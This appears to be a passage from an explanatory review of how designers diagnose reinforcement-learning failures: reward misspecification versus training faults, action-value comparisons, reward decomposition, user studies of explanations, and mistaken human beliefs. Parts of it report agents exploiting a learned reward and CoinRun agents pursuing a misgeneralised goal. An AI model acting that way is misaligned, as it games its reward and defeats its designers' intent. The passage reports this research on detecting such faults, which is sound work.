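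$$\text{Pit: } -0.1\,(1+\gamma+\gamma^2)+5\,\gamma^3 \approx 4.00$$

The agents earned less than they could have under the reward as written, so this is a learning failure. The pits are closer than the goal and end the episode, so the agents rarely got far enough to learn the goal's reward.

With a pit reward of +20, all ten agents again walked into a pit. The pit route was worth 16.86 under this reward, so the agents had found the best policy, and the fault was in the reward function.

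Changing the pit reward back to −10 would fix the behaviour in both cases, since Jueng's agents reliably reach the goal under the normal rewards. So even if changing the reward fixes the behaviour, the reward may not have been the cause. With a pit reward of +5, better exploration would also have fixed it.

### Where the best two actions swap places

Jueng found by numerical search that a pit becomes the best destination once its reward exceeds 7.774. The same figure follows from a single decision, on the square directly above one of the pits. If the agent steps down, it gets the pit reward at once. If it walks on, it needs five moves to reach the goal, which are worth

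$$-0.1\,(1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\gamma^3)+10\,\gamma^4 \approx -0.371+8.145 = 7.774$$

The threshold is the same from the start because a best route to the goal and a shortest route to the pit both pass through this square. Their first three moves are identical, so they cancel out.

The agent has two other actions here. It can go back, or bump into the edge of the grid, which costs 0.1 and leaves it where it was. These are the correct values if the agent behaves optimally after its first move:

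| First move | Pit reward +5 | +7.5 | +8 | +20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk on | 7.77 | 7.77 | 7.77 | 17.86 |
| Step into the pit | 5.00 | 7.50 | 8.00 | 20.00 |
| Bump into the edge | 7.29 | 7.29 | 7.50 | 18.90 |
| Go back | 6.82 | 6.82 | 7.03 | 17.86 |

The best and second-best actions swap places at +7.774. Further from that threshold, the second-best action is a wasted move. At +5, bumping into the edge and then walking to the goal is better than taking the pit, so the pit comes last. At +20, an agent that walked on would then turn round and head for a pit instead of going to the goal. This is the one-step problem again, so the second-best action reflects the choice between pit and goal only when the two are close in value.

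### Checking the ranking against the best policy

In general, the designer can check for a training failure by comparing the agent's learned ranking of two actions with their ranking under the best policy for the written reward. If the rankings differ, training has failed, but the reward function may also be flawed, since she might dislike the best policy too. If the rankings agree and she still prefers the lower-ranked action, she should examine the reward function or ask whether she has misjudged the situation.

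When the pit's reward is +5, an agent that has never reached the goal can value walking on from the square above the pit at 4.32 at most, which is the return from taking one step and then going to the pit. It therefore ranks the pit ahead of walking on by at least 0.68. In the correct ranking, walking on is ahead by 2.77.

The 4.32 could be accurate, since this agent may well go back to the pit after the first step. Confirming that the agent's values are accurate therefore shows only that it predicts its own behaviour well. The investigator also needs to know what a better policy could achieve.

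### When nobody can calculate the best policy

Jueng calculated the best policy exactly, which requires a complete model of a small task. For larger tasks, a designer may still show that a better policy exists by finding one. *Learning from the Test* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2026) presents Delta, a tool that automates this search. Delta runs an agent from many unusual starting states, looking for crashes, and records what happens. It then trains a second agent, the *challenger*, on those records alone and runs both agents from the same starting states. Whenever the challenger earns more total reward, Delta reports a fault. In five simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pole and making a two-legged figure walk, it reported an average of 2,518 faults per task.

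If a task involves no chance, one such case is enough to show that the agent could have earned more. The test is useful here because He and colleagues take the written reward as given, so a flaw in the reward can't produce a fault report. However, they counted every shortfall in their experiments, however small, so some of the faults may be trivial. They also argue that a challenger's failure to win confirms that the agent is close to optimal. This seems too strong, because a challenger that learned only from the pit-seeking agents' training episodes would never see the goal. Delta's varied starting states reduce this risk but don't remove it.

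Training several agents with different random seeds is simpler. If they rank the two actions differently, the designer shouldn't read much into any one agent's ranking. Even if they agree, they may all have failed in the same way, as Jueng's ten agents did. The designer can learn more by changing how the agents explore, for example by adding random moves or starting some episodes near the goal, and by training them for longer.

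The total reward can also be a clue. *SOLE-R1* (2026) concerns robots whose reward comes from a model that estimates their progress from video. It distinguishes two kinds of failure. If perceived success is high but true success is low, this indicates that the robot has exploited the reward, whereas low success on both measures indicates that the reward was too weak a signal to learn from. A low total therefore doesn't rule out a problem with the reward function, which can rank behaviours correctly and still be too flat or noisy for training. The designer also needs to know roughly what counts as a high total. For example, 4.00 might seem a good return on Jueng's grid to someone who didn't know that 6.38 was possible.

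If she has a simulator, she can make the agent take the alternative action in the disputed state, repeat the simulation many times and average the returns. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, show how much this can improve on learned values in language models that solve mathematics problems step by step. A separate network estimated the chance of success from each partial solution, but it was barely better than chance at ranking alternative next steps. They replaced its estimates with the average result of fresh continuations from the same point, and training then reached the other methods' best accuracy up to three times faster. This is easy with text, because the model can continue from the partial solution. A robot in a real plaza can't go back to the same moment, so it would need a good simulator.

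Simulations are noisy, though. If two actions each succeed about half the time and she simulates each 100 times, the standard error of the difference is about 7 percentage points. She also has to force the alternative for long enough, as on the plaza. Forcing one step gives the pit-seeking agent 4.32, while forcing all five moves to the goal gives 7.77.

### Why the runner-up's value is often less reliable

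Agents learn action values from experience, and they have much less experience of actions they don't prefer. Suppose an agent has four actions and chooses at random 10% of the time. It takes its preferred action 92.5% of the time and each of the others 2.5% of the time, so the preferred action gets 37 times as much data as the runner-up.

An agent that is still learning is also more likely to keep an estimate of the runner-up that is too low than one that is too high. If it overestimates the runner-up by enough, it will switch to that action, earn less than expected and lower the estimate. If it underestimates the runner-up, it will keep choosing something else, and only random exploration can correct the mistake. This makes the agent's preferred action look further ahead of the runner-up than it is.

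In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) trained pairs of networks on identical experience, but let only one in each pair choose the actions. They observed that the two networks usually gave similar values to the actions the active one preferred, and agreed less about the others. After 100 million steps, the two preferred different actions in more than 75% of states, on average over 57 Atari games. The passive network generally played much worse. It did relatively better when the active network made more random moves, which provided data on more actions. Randomness in the game itself made no substantial difference.

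A designer can apply the same idea by training a second value network on the robot's experience. If the two networks give different values for the detour, she should not rely on the action gap. Similar values are weaker evidence that the gap is reliable, because both networks learned from the same data and may both be wrong about whatever the data leaves out.

Agents that learn only from a fixed set of records can keep overestimates too, because they never try an action and learn that it is bad. *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction* (2019) explains that value estimates are reliable only for actions like those in the training data. In the paper's example, a simulated running robot learned from an expert's records. Its estimated values were enormous but its actual returns were negative, and more data did not solve the problem.

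Even the order of the best two actions can be unstable. Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, found that in typical Atari agents, a single training update changes the preferred action in about 10% of states. More than 50 practitioners they surveyed had given a median estimate of 1,000 updates for a change that large. In Pong, each update still changed the preferred action in about 5% of states after the agent had stopped improving. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) describes the mechanism, in which an update also shifts the network's outputs for states outside the training batch, and the resulting changes in values and policy then affect each other.

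Small action gaps seem to be part of the cause. When Schaul and colleagues used a learning rule that widens the gaps, the preferred action changed much less often. The designer can easily check whether her robot's preferred action is changing by saving several versions of its network from late in training. If some of them prefer the detour, she can conclude little from the final version not preferring it.

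### Finding the faulty component

Splitting values by reward component can help locate a training fault. In *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, James MacGlashan and colleagues at Sony AI adapt soft actor-critic (SAC), a common algorithm for continuous actions. SAC trains one network, the *actor*, to choose actions and others, the *critics*, to estimate their values. It also gives the agent a bonus for varied behaviour. In their version, SAC-D, each critic estimates a separate value for every reward component and for the bonus. Because all these estimates are for the actor's policy, SAC-D avoids HRA's false component values.

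SAC has two critics and uses the lower estimate, because learned values tend to be too high. SAC-D takes every component from the critic with the lower total. Suppose one critic gives −10 for time and −6 for near-misses, a total of −16, while the other gives −11 and −4, a total of −15. SAC-D uses both values from the first critic, because taking the lower value for each component separately would give −17, which is lower than either critic's total.

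Decomposition can create learning problems of its own. In a task with a simulated four-legged robot, SAC-D did much worse than SAC. The researchers traced this to rare episodes that ended early, which produced large errors in the component values. In SAC, these errors may partly cancel because the critic is trained only on the total. A method that stops one component's errors from dominating the updates solved the problem, and with it SAC-D slightly outperformed SAC across eight tasks. But in one task the method cut SAC-D's training speed from 142 steps per second to 26, compared with 174 for SAC.

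A continuous action has no second-best action, so MacGlashan and colleagues measure how far removing a component would push the agent's choice. The *influence* of component $i$ is

$$I_i(s)=\lambda\,\big\lVert \nabla_a Q(s,a)-\nabla_a Q_{\neg i}(s,a)\big\rVert$$

where $Q$ is the total action value, $Q_{\neg i}$ is the total without component $i$, and $\lambda$ is a step size. The gradient $\nabla_a$ measures how steeply a value changes as the action changes, and in which direction. The two totals differ only by $w_iQ_i$, so the formula simplifies to

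$$I_i(s)=\lambda\,|w_i|\,\big\lVert\nabla_a Q_i(s,a)\big\rVert$$

A component's influence is therefore how steeply its weighted value changes at the chosen action. Even a component with a very large value has no influence if the agent will receive the same amount whatever it does.

Suppose the delivery robot is choosing its speed. At the speed it picks, going slightly faster would gain 2 points for time per unit of speed, and lose 1.5 for near-misses and 0.5 for energy use. These influences make up 50%, 37.5% and 12.5% of their combined size. The gains and losses balance because the robot has picked the best speed, and this limits what the measure can show. With only two components, the slopes at the best action are equal and opposite (unless the action is at the edge of its range), so each component gets 50% however the designer weights them.

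MacGlashan and colleagues use these tools to diagnose three faults. In Lunar Lander, the predicted value of the landing bonus stayed flat after touchdown, even though the bonus was getting closer. The game waits many steps before it gives the bonus, and the agent's observations don't change during the wait, so they didn't show how much time had passed. The researchers added the time since the lander stopped moving to the observations and trained new value networks. Over the last 25 steps of successful landings, the typical prediction error fell from 5.61 to 1.05, and the correlation between predicted and actual returns rose from 0.52 to nearly 1. The reward was fine, and longer training on the old observations would not have helped.

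They also found positive predictions for the crash component, which can only be zero or negative. They corrected these by capping the training targets at zero and penalising positive predictions, which made the values easier to interpret but did not improve the landings. The fault was worst when they cut the agent's memory of past experience from a million steps to 20,000, so it may be milder under normal conditions.

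The third fault did affect behaviour. A two-legged robot had to walk over obstacles, with a reward for moving forward and a penalty for falling. Early in training, the penalty had far more influence than the reward, the predicted reward for progress was close to zero, and the robot often stood still. The researchers lowered the weight on falling to 0.01 and gradually raised it back to 1. Over the first 200,000 updates, these robots made significantly more progress than robots trained with a constant penalty weight. (According to the appendix, the weight took about a million updates to recover, but the printed formula would restore it within about 10,000.) The original weight hindered learning, but nothing in the experiment suggests that it was wrong for a trained robot. A designer who saw the robot standing still and permanently reduced the penalty could end up with a robot that falls too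 often.

These examples come from familiar tasks in which SAC-D eventually learned good policies without any of the remedies. They show that component values can reveal a fault, but not how often an engineer would find an unknown fault this way.

### When the reward was right but the policy pursues something else

A policy can also earn high rewards throughout training and go wrong only in a new setting. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the only reward is 10 points for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still avoided obstacles skilfully, but it usually ignored the coin and ran to the end. Similarly, if every customer in training lived behind the fountain, the delivery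 robot might learn to go there instead of to the customer.

They call this *goal misgeneralisation*, meaning that the agent keeps its abilities in the new setting but acts as if it had a different goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) extends the definition beyond reinforcement learning and adds that the system must still be able to achieve the intended goal, so an agent that only gets stuck in unfamiliar levels doesn't qualify.

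Langosco and colleagues use the score to distinguish this failure from reward misspecification. An agent with a misspecified reward behaves badly and scores highly, while the CoinRun agent scores badly by a correct reward function. Checking the agent against the best policy also reveals the fault, because the written reward ranks going to the coin above running past it. But the usual remedies for a learning failure may not help. The agent already reached the coin reliably in the training levels, so more practice on them would probably change little. Raising the weight on the coin would be pointless because nothing else earns any reward. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, however, greatly reduced the problem.

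*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why a few such levels can matter so much. Suppose returns range from 0 to 1, and the wrong goal leads to worse behaviour than the right one in only a fraction $\alpha$ of the training levels. A policy that pursues the wrong goal then loses at most $\alpha$ in average return. If training stops within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible average, it can settle on that policy whenever $\alpha \le \varepsilon$. This proves only that the failure is possible.

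Their remedy is to concentrate training on levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best policy. They prove that an agent whose largest shortfall is within $\varepsilon$ of the smallest achievable value will be within $\varepsilon$ of optimal in any mix of the available levels. In their grid experiments, agents trained with methods that approximate this approach misgeneralised less than agents given standard training, but sometimes still failed. The approach also assumes that the reward function is correct in the unusual levels, where designers are perhaps most likely to have overlooked something.

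The wrong goal may come from an earlier stage of training. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach an object of a particular shape and colour in a maze. Most of the agents then had a second stage of training with a different object. The researchers placed each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first. A single score for each object predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of pairs that had not been used to calculate the scores, so the choices were fairly consistent. Agents still tended to pursue features of their first object after the second stage, even when those features no longer earned reward. An investigator could not explain such a preference from the current reward function alone.

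An investigator also can't always rely on the action values. In CoinRun, the critic gave high values to the end of the level whether or not a coin was there. When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall passable, the critic's estimate was highest just in front of it, yet the agent walked through the wall all 114 times it got there. The actor had apparently learned to move right, while the critic had learned to value being at the wall. If an agent has a separate actor and critic, the investigator should check that the actor takes the action the critic ranks first. If it doesn't, the critic's second-best action may not be the action the actor ranks second either.

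## Can people judge the agent's priorities from such comparisons?

If the delivery robot's training went well and its component values are accurate, the comparison between cutting through the plaza and going round it correctly shows why the robot ranked the routes as it did. But somebody still has to interpret the comparison. The designer knows what each component means because she wrote the reward function, but the shopkeeper doesn't, and an engineer from another team may have little information beyond the bars. Several experiments have tested how much people learn from such explanations, mostly with people who had little or no background in AI.

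### Reading the reward bars

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* reports an experiment with 124 people, none of whom had majored in computer science or taken an AI course. They watched an agent play a simple strategy game in which it had to attack one quarter of the map each turn. The agent gained points for damaging enemies and lost points for damage to itself or its friends. One group saw only the game. A second also saw reward bars, which split the value of each possible attack into six components. A third saw the game with *saliency maps*, which highlight the parts of the agent's input that most affect its values, and a fourth saw both bars and maps.

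At each of 14 decisions, people predicted where the agent would attack, then saw what it did along with their group's explanation. At the end they wrote descriptions of how the agent made its decisions, which the researchers scored on how well they covered four basic concepts, such as the agent's aim of maximising its score. People who had seen both bars and maps scored significantly higher than those who had seen only the game. When the researchers compared everyone who had seen bars with everyone who hadn't, the bars made a significant difference (p = 0.012). The evidence for the maps was weaker (p = 0.086).

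The accuracy of people's predictions varied widely between decisions and did not improve over the session. When the agent did something counter-intuitive, every group scored 25% or less, no better than guessing. At three other decisions, the people with both explanations predicted worst and those with neither predicted best. People made each prediction before seeing the explanation for that decision, so the bars could help only through what people had learned from earlier decisions.

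The study's closest example of people finding a fault was what the researchers called the agent's paranoia. The agent's reward bars showed large expected losses from damage to friends, even for attacks on enemies, although the trained agent seemed never to attack a friend if it had any other option. The researchers traced this to the SARSA learning rule, which had included the agent's random exploratory attacks in its estimates. Eight people mentioned the problem, all of them among those who had seen the bars. They were only about one in eight of that group, but nobody had been asked to look for faults. The fault was in the learned values rather than the reward function, so a designer would have been wrong to respond by lowering the penalty for damage to friends.

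Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, asked people directly about agents' priorities. They trained some agents to drive on a simulated highway and others to play Ms. Pac-Man, and varied the rewards so that the agents had different priorities. For each pair of reward components, participants said which one the agent prioritized or that it was indifferent, so guessing would be right about a third of the time. Some participants saw still images with reward bars, and others saw short videos without bars. The situations were chosen either by Amir and Amir's importance score or at random from the agent's runs.

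The bars improved accuracy significantly in both tasks, with 127 people in the highway study and 159 in the Pac-Man study. Choosing important situations helped only in Pac-Man, and only people who saw no bars. One comparison was particularly hard. A driving agent received 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes, and these are the shares of people who recognised that it put speed first:

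| | Random situations | Important situations |
|---|---|---|
| Videos | 18% | 26% |
| Reward bars | 44% | 55% |

Even with the most helpful combination, only 55% of the answers were correct. The groups were small, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 41% to 69%.

The Pac-Man result provides little evidence about comparing actions, because the bars showed only the action the agent chose. Septon and colleagues also acknowledge that the task may have suited reward decomposition too well. They could not read the agents' priorities directly from the reward weights. With equal weights on all the components, an agent concentrated on ordinary pills worth 1 point each, even though a ghost was worth at least 20, because the maze contains so many pills. They therefore determined the right answers by watching the agents play and inspecting their action values, which are what the bars display.

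Another problem is that the bars showed what determined each choice, but not necessarily how much of each reward the agent would later receive. Septon and colleagues trained their agents with HRA, in which the values of different reward components can be based on different future actions.

### Watching the alternative unfold

Amitai and colleagues developed COViz (Counterfactual Outcome Visualization), which turns the comparison into a video because numbers do not show what the agent would have done. As the agent runs in a simulator, the program saves each state reached and makes the agent take an alternative action. The agent then follows its usual policy for a few steps while the program records what happens. Afterward, the program restores the saved state, lets the agent take its preferred action and moves on to the next state.

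The alternative is the second-best action by default. Amitai and colleagues assume that the agent was most likely to take this action instead, and that it is often the most informative one for non-experts. A user could also ask for the worst action or name one of her own, though their study did not test these options. In their highway videos, the agent's car is green, and a red rectangle marks where it would have been after the second-best action. The two start in the same place and then separate.

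The program makes this comparison at every state, which produces far too many videos to watch. It therefore ranks the states by

$$\text{Im}(s_i) = \big|V(s^{p}_{i+k}) - V(s^{q}_{i+k})\big|$$

where $V$ is the expected return from a state, $s^{p}_{i+k}$ is the state the agent reaches $k$ steps after its chosen action, and $s^{q}_{i+k}$ is the one it reaches after the alternative. In the studies $k$ was 7, and people saw four situations for each agent. This score favours situations in which the alternative leaves the agent much better or worse off, so a designer who wanted to check her weights would need a different one to find the close decisions.

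Amitai and colleagues tested the videos with three driving agents, each with different priorities among speed, lane changes and keeping to the right-most lane. In the first study, each of 115 people saw one type of explanation. In the second, 49 people saw all three of the main types, each with a different agent. The table gives the share of correct answers about which of two components an agent cared about more:

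| Explanation | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary videos | 31% | not tested |
| COViz | 42% | 40% |
| Reward bars | 45% | 48% |
| COViz and reward bars | 64% | 63% |

*Explaining Agent Preferences & Behavior* (Septon, Amitai and Amir, 2023), an earlier short account of this work, mentions that people could also answer that the agent was indifferent. If so, guessing would give about 33% accuracy, and people who saw only ordinary videos learned nothing useful about priorities. People did significantly better with the combination than with either explanation alone in both studies. People in the second study always saw the combination last, so practice may have helped them, but accuracy was nearly the same in the first study, which avoided this problem.

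The reason the combination worked is less clear. People who saw only reward bars saw them for the chosen action, while those who saw the combination had bars for both the chosen action and the alternative. No group saw both sets of bars without a video, so the gain of 15 to 19 percentage points might come from the video, the second set of bars or both. This matters for diagnosing a reward because the second set of bars is easy to produce, while the video requires a simulator.

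Participants' preferences did not match what had helped them. In the second study, 26 of the 49 participants ranked the combination last, and 28 ranked COViz alone first. One participant called the combination too confusing. In the first study, ordinary videos had the highest average satisfaction rating and the lowest accuracy, though the differences in satisfaction were not statistically significant.

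### When a contrast slows people down

Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (2022). They showed participants a maze and a decision tree, a chart of yes-or-no questions about the agent's position, and asked them to predict the agent's move from a marked square. In a *complete* tree, every branch ended in a move. In a *contrastive* tree, some branches ended instead in a statement that the agent would do the same as Alice, another player whose rule the participants had memorised. Alice moves up if her vertical position is below 10 and down otherwise, and stays put if something blocks her way.

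The researchers varied the size of the trees and analysed the answers of 51 people. They excluded another 36 who had failed the practice questions, so the results may not apply to people who find decision trees difficult. People answered faster with the complete tree when it was smaller than the contrastive one and when both were large. They also rated it easier whenever it was small. When the contrastive tree was smaller, speed and difficulty ratings did not differ significantly. Accuracy ranged from 72% to 92% and did not differ significantly between the two types. Narayanan and colleagues conclude that complete explanations of reasonable size are often preferable and never worse.

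This does not contradict the COViz results, because the contrast served a different purpose. In the maze, both trees described the same policy, and the contrastive one was meant to save space. People had to recall Alice's rule and apply it before they could answer. COViz showed the alternative on screen, which added information that an ordinary video lacked. The questions also differed, because people in the maze study could follow a decision tree to the right move without knowing what the agent was trying to achieve. The researchers had generated the maze policies at random, without a reward function, so there were no priorities to discover.

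The maze study suggests that people should not have to remember the alternative. A designer who wants the shopkeeper's opinion should probably show her both routes in full, with their times and near-misses, instead of describing only how one differs from the other.

### Confidence and accuracy

Researchers often evaluate explanations by asking people how satisfied or confident they feel. In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) argue that such ratings cannot show whether an explanation works, and that researchers should also measure what people can do with it. For debugging, they suggest testing whether people can predict the agent's next actions, identify its overall goal or next sub-goal, or say what would have to change for it to act differently. The time people take is another measure, though a noisy one. They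 also recommend including a group that gets no explanation, to show how well people do unaided.

People may easily guess the agent's next action, and in a long task a single action reveals little about what the agent is pursuing. Testing whether people can identify the agent's goals is closer to testing whether they understand its rewards, but it requires several reward functions and an agent trained on each.

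In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) ran such a test with 100 people. They trained four agents to play Ms. Pac-Man with different rewards. One agent earned points for eating dots, another for eating energy pills and ghosts, and a third for surviving. The fourth lost points for every step it stayed alive, so it learned to die quickly. Participants saw a situation from the game with an explanation and chose which of the four goals the agent had, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

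Participants were right 53% of the time when the explanation was a video of what the agent had done in a similar situation during training. They were right 35% of the time with a chart of the agent's expected rewards over the next 40 steps, which uses the researchers' own method of splitting values by time. Much of the chart's accuracy came from the agent whose goal was to die, because it was the only one with negative rewards. Accuracy with the chart averaged about 30% for the other three goals. Participants were right 29% of the time with a sentence describing the agent's next action and 23% with a saliency map. With the saliency map, the most popular answer was wrong for all four goals.

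The participants were often overconfident, and their ratings of how well they understood an explanation did not correlate with their accuracy. Confident answers were more likely to be right when the explanation was a video, but less likely when it was a sentence about the next action. So an objector who says an explanation has convinced her may have misunderstood it.

The agent rewarded for dying is a useful case because few designers would want such a reward in a normal game. People identified its goal about 45% of the time with the video and 51% with the chart of expected rewards, even though they were choosing from a list that included the right answer. Someone looking for an unknown fault would have no such list. But none of the four explanations compared the agent's action with an alternative, so the study doesn't show how much seeing a second-best action would have helped.

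### What the participants had to decide

The studies asked people different questions, and only some of the questions concerned priorities:

| Study | What people saw | What they had to say |
|---|---|---|
| *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* | Reward bars, saliency maps, both or neither | Where the agent would attack, and how it made decisions |
| Septon and colleagues | Videos or reward bars | Which of two components the agent put first |
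| Amitai and colleagues | The outcomes of two actions, reward bars or both | Which of two components the agent cared about more |
| Narayanan and colleagues | A decision tree, with or without references to Alice | The agent's next move |
| Towers and colleagues | A video, chart, sentence or saliency map | Which of four goals the agent had |

None of these studies asked people to decide whether the reward function was wrong. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) describes a trial in which 70 people had to identify the causes of an agent's failures, but those causes were features of the agent's surroundings. Sukkerd and colleagues came closest by asking people whether a robot's route was the best one at given prices.

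To make that judgment, a person has to identify the agent's priorities, compare them with the ones it should have, and consider whether poor training could explain the behaviour. A ranking of priorities also doesn't show how much of one thing the agent would trade for another. On the plaza, the designer needs to know whether a near-miss is worth more than 4.33 units of time. Someone could correctly report that the robot prioritises time over avoiding near-misses without knowing whether the weight is right.

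A direct test would plant a known fault in some agents, such as a wrong reward weight, a missing reward component, or too little training, and leave other agents without faults. Researchers could then count how often people named the right cause, with and without seeing the second-best action.

### When the objection rests on a false belief

Even if the shopkeeper understands the robot's priorities, she may object because she is wrong about the facts. Suppose she thinks the detour takes 12 units of time instead of 16. With the robot's weights, going round would then be worth −16 and cutting through −18, so she should prefer the detour. Anyone who agrees with every weight will object if she believes the detour takes less than 14 units. If the designer treated that objection as a disagreement about the weights, she would raise the near-miss weight above 4.33 for no reason.

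The designer can test for this by asking the shopkeeper to estimate how long the detour takes and how many near-misses it avoids. If her estimates differ from the robot's figures, the designer can check which are right, correct the shopkeeper if necessary and ask for her judgment again. If the shopkeeper then drops her objection, it was probably based on a mistake about the facts, but if she still objects, that is better evidence that she disagrees with the weights or that the reward leaves something out.

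Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, build a formal theory around such mismatches. They separate the reward function from the *domain*, which consists of the states, the actions, the probabilities of what each action leads to, the discount factor and the starting state. The robot acts in a domain $\mathcal{D}^R$. The person has her own beliefs about what the robot can do and what would happen, which form another domain, $\mathcal{D}^H$. She also has a set of expectations about where the robot should and shouldn't go. Each expectation has the form

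$$e = \langle S_e,\ \mathcal{O},\ k \rangle$$

where $S_e$ is a set of states, $\mathcal{O}$ is a relation such as "equals" or "is greater than", and $k$ is a number between 0 and 1. A policy satisfies the expectation if its total discounted frequency of visits to the states in $S_e$ stands in that relation to $k$. "Never drive through the flower bed" becomes a frequency equal to 0 for the flower bed, and "reach the customer" becomes a frequency greater than 0 for the customer's door.

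A reward function is *human-sufficient* if every policy the person thinks the robot might choose under it would satisfy all her expectations in $\mathcal{D}^H$. A human-sufficient reward function is *misspecified* if at least one policy that is optimal under it in $\mathcal{D}^R$ violates at least one of those expectations. This can happen because of a wrong weight or a missing component, but also because the person is wrong about the world, even if she knows exactly what she wants and writes a reward that would achieve it in the world she imagines.

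Mechergui and Sreedharan then prove that in some cases no reward function can be human-sufficient without being misspecified. Their example is an agent with two switches, one of which leads to a safe end state and the other to an unsafe one. The person mistakes each switch for the other. Any reward she would accept makes the agent press the switch she believes is safe, which sends it to the unsafe state. They conclude that in such cases it makes no sense to search for the person's one true reward function.

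The example depends on what the designer can reward. In this setup, an agent earns reward by taking an action in a state, and it can take no action in the end states, so she can only reward pressing one switch or the other. If she could reward reaching the safe state, the same reward function would work whatever she believed about the switches. This is a good reason to reward outcomes instead of the actions that supposedly lead to them. Rewarding outcomes doesn't help when the expectations are impossible to meet. If the shopkeeper expects the robot to stay off the plaza and still arrive within 12 units of time, no reward function can satisfy her, because every route round the plaza takes longer.

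### Asking about expectations

Since the reward function may be unreliable, Mechergui and Sreedharan propose inferring the expectations behind it. Their method handles expectations about which places the robot must visit and which it must never visit. It assumes that the robot knows the person's beliefs about the domain, $\mathcal{D}^H$, and that every optimal policy for the reward function she wrote would satisfy her if those beliefs were true.

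The robot first works out the optimal policies in her version of the world. She can't have meant to forbid a place that one of them visits, so the possible forbidden places are those that no optimal policy visits. Similarly, the possible required places are those that every optimal policy visits. For each place, the robot uses linear programming to check whether some optimal policy visits it and whether some optimal policy avoids it. Both lists usually contain places she doesn't care about, since an optimal route may avoid a street just because the street is out of the way.

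The robot then looks for a policy in the real domain that avoids all the possible forbidden places and visits all the possible required ones. If it finds one, it needs to ask nothing. Otherwise, it finds the policy that comes closest and asks about the places where that policy falls short. Suppose the designer thinks that a gate on the detour is open, but it is locked, and the only other way round is a service lane that no best route on her map would use. The robot would ask whether it needs to go through the gate and whether it needs to avoid the lane. Each answer either removes a place from the lists or makes it a fixed requirement, and the robot tries again. It stops when it finds a suitable policy, establishes that none exists or runs out of places to ask about. (As printed, the formula requires the frequency of visits to a required place to be at least zero, which is true of every policy.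 A working version needs a small positive minimum.)

Mechergui and Sreedharan tested the method on five kinds of grid task, in which the simulated person was wrong about things like obstacles, doors or a moving walkway. The average number of questions per task ranged from 1.4 to about 14, on grids with up to 144 squares, and even the largest grids took less than five minutes. Another method that also asks questions solved none of the tasks within half an hour. A third method, a simplified version of inverse reward design, treats the written reward as evidence about the intended one. It violated between about one and six expectations on average.

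The second comparison was somewhat unequal, because the simplified method could not ask questions. More importantly, no people took part. The program answered every question from a list of correct answers, and the robot knew all the person's false beliefs in advance. On the plaza, finding out what the shopkeeper believes may be the hardest part.

Another difficulty is that the theory assumes expectations carry over directly from the imagined world to the real one, but an expectation may depend on a false belief. If the shopkeeper wants the robot to stay off the plaza because she wrongly thinks it is crowded at three o'clock, a robot that met her expectation would detour around an empty plaza every afternoon. She would probably rather know that it was empty. So the designer should ask what an expectation is for before treating it as a requirement.

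### Options the person never considered

A person with accurate beliefs about the two routes can still give a misleading answer if she doesn't know about a third. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts. A cheaper packet with more peanuts is on the same shelf, but its packaging is dull and she doesn't notice it. A robot that assumes she saw both will infer that she likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

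The *choice set*, written $C$, is the set of options the person chose from. Freedman and colleagues use the same kind of choice model as Bobu and colleagues, which gives an option $c$ the probability

$$P(c \mid \theta, C) = \frac{e^{\beta r_\theta(c)}}{\sum_{c' \in C} e^{\beta r_\theta(c')}}$$

where $\theta$ stands for the reward weights, $r_\theta(c)$ is the expected reward of the option under those weights, and $\beta$ is again her consistency. The sum covers every option in the choice set. If the robot adds an option that she never considered, her choice looks like evidence that she prefers what she chose to that option too.

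The same mistake can affect the plaza if the robot also has the option of crossing slowly. Suppose that the shopkeeper thinks it can only cross fast or go round, and that she would accept a near-miss weight of 4.6. With the earlier figures for each route, the total values would then be:

| Route | Value at a near-miss weight of 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Cross slowly | −20.52 |
| Go round | −20.80 |
| Cross fast | −21.20 |

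The shopkeeper objects to the fast crossing and asks for the detour, the better of the two options she knows about. If the designer assumes that she also considered and rejected the slow crossing, the inferred weight will be above 5, because only then is the detour better than crossing slowly. The retrained robot will take the detour, although the shopkeeper would have preferred it to cross slowly.

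Freedman and colleagues measured the effects of such mistakes in simulation. A simulated person demonstrated a route across a grid with patches of lava, and a robot inferred the weights from it while assuming the wrong set of possible routes. When the best route was in both the person's actual set and the robot's assumed set, the robot tended to be overconfident if it assumed too few options and underconfident if it assumed too many. The mistake was usually harmless, with a median loss of zero in every category they tested, because the inferred weights still led to an equally good route.

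They also prove that the losses average out to zero if the person makes the same choice from either set and any pair of sets is as likely as the same pair with the roles reversed. Each harmful mistake then has an equally likely counterpart that helps by the same amount. Real mistakes are unlikely to be so balanced, because a planner can list thousands of routes that a bystander has never thought of, while the reverse is presumably much rarer.

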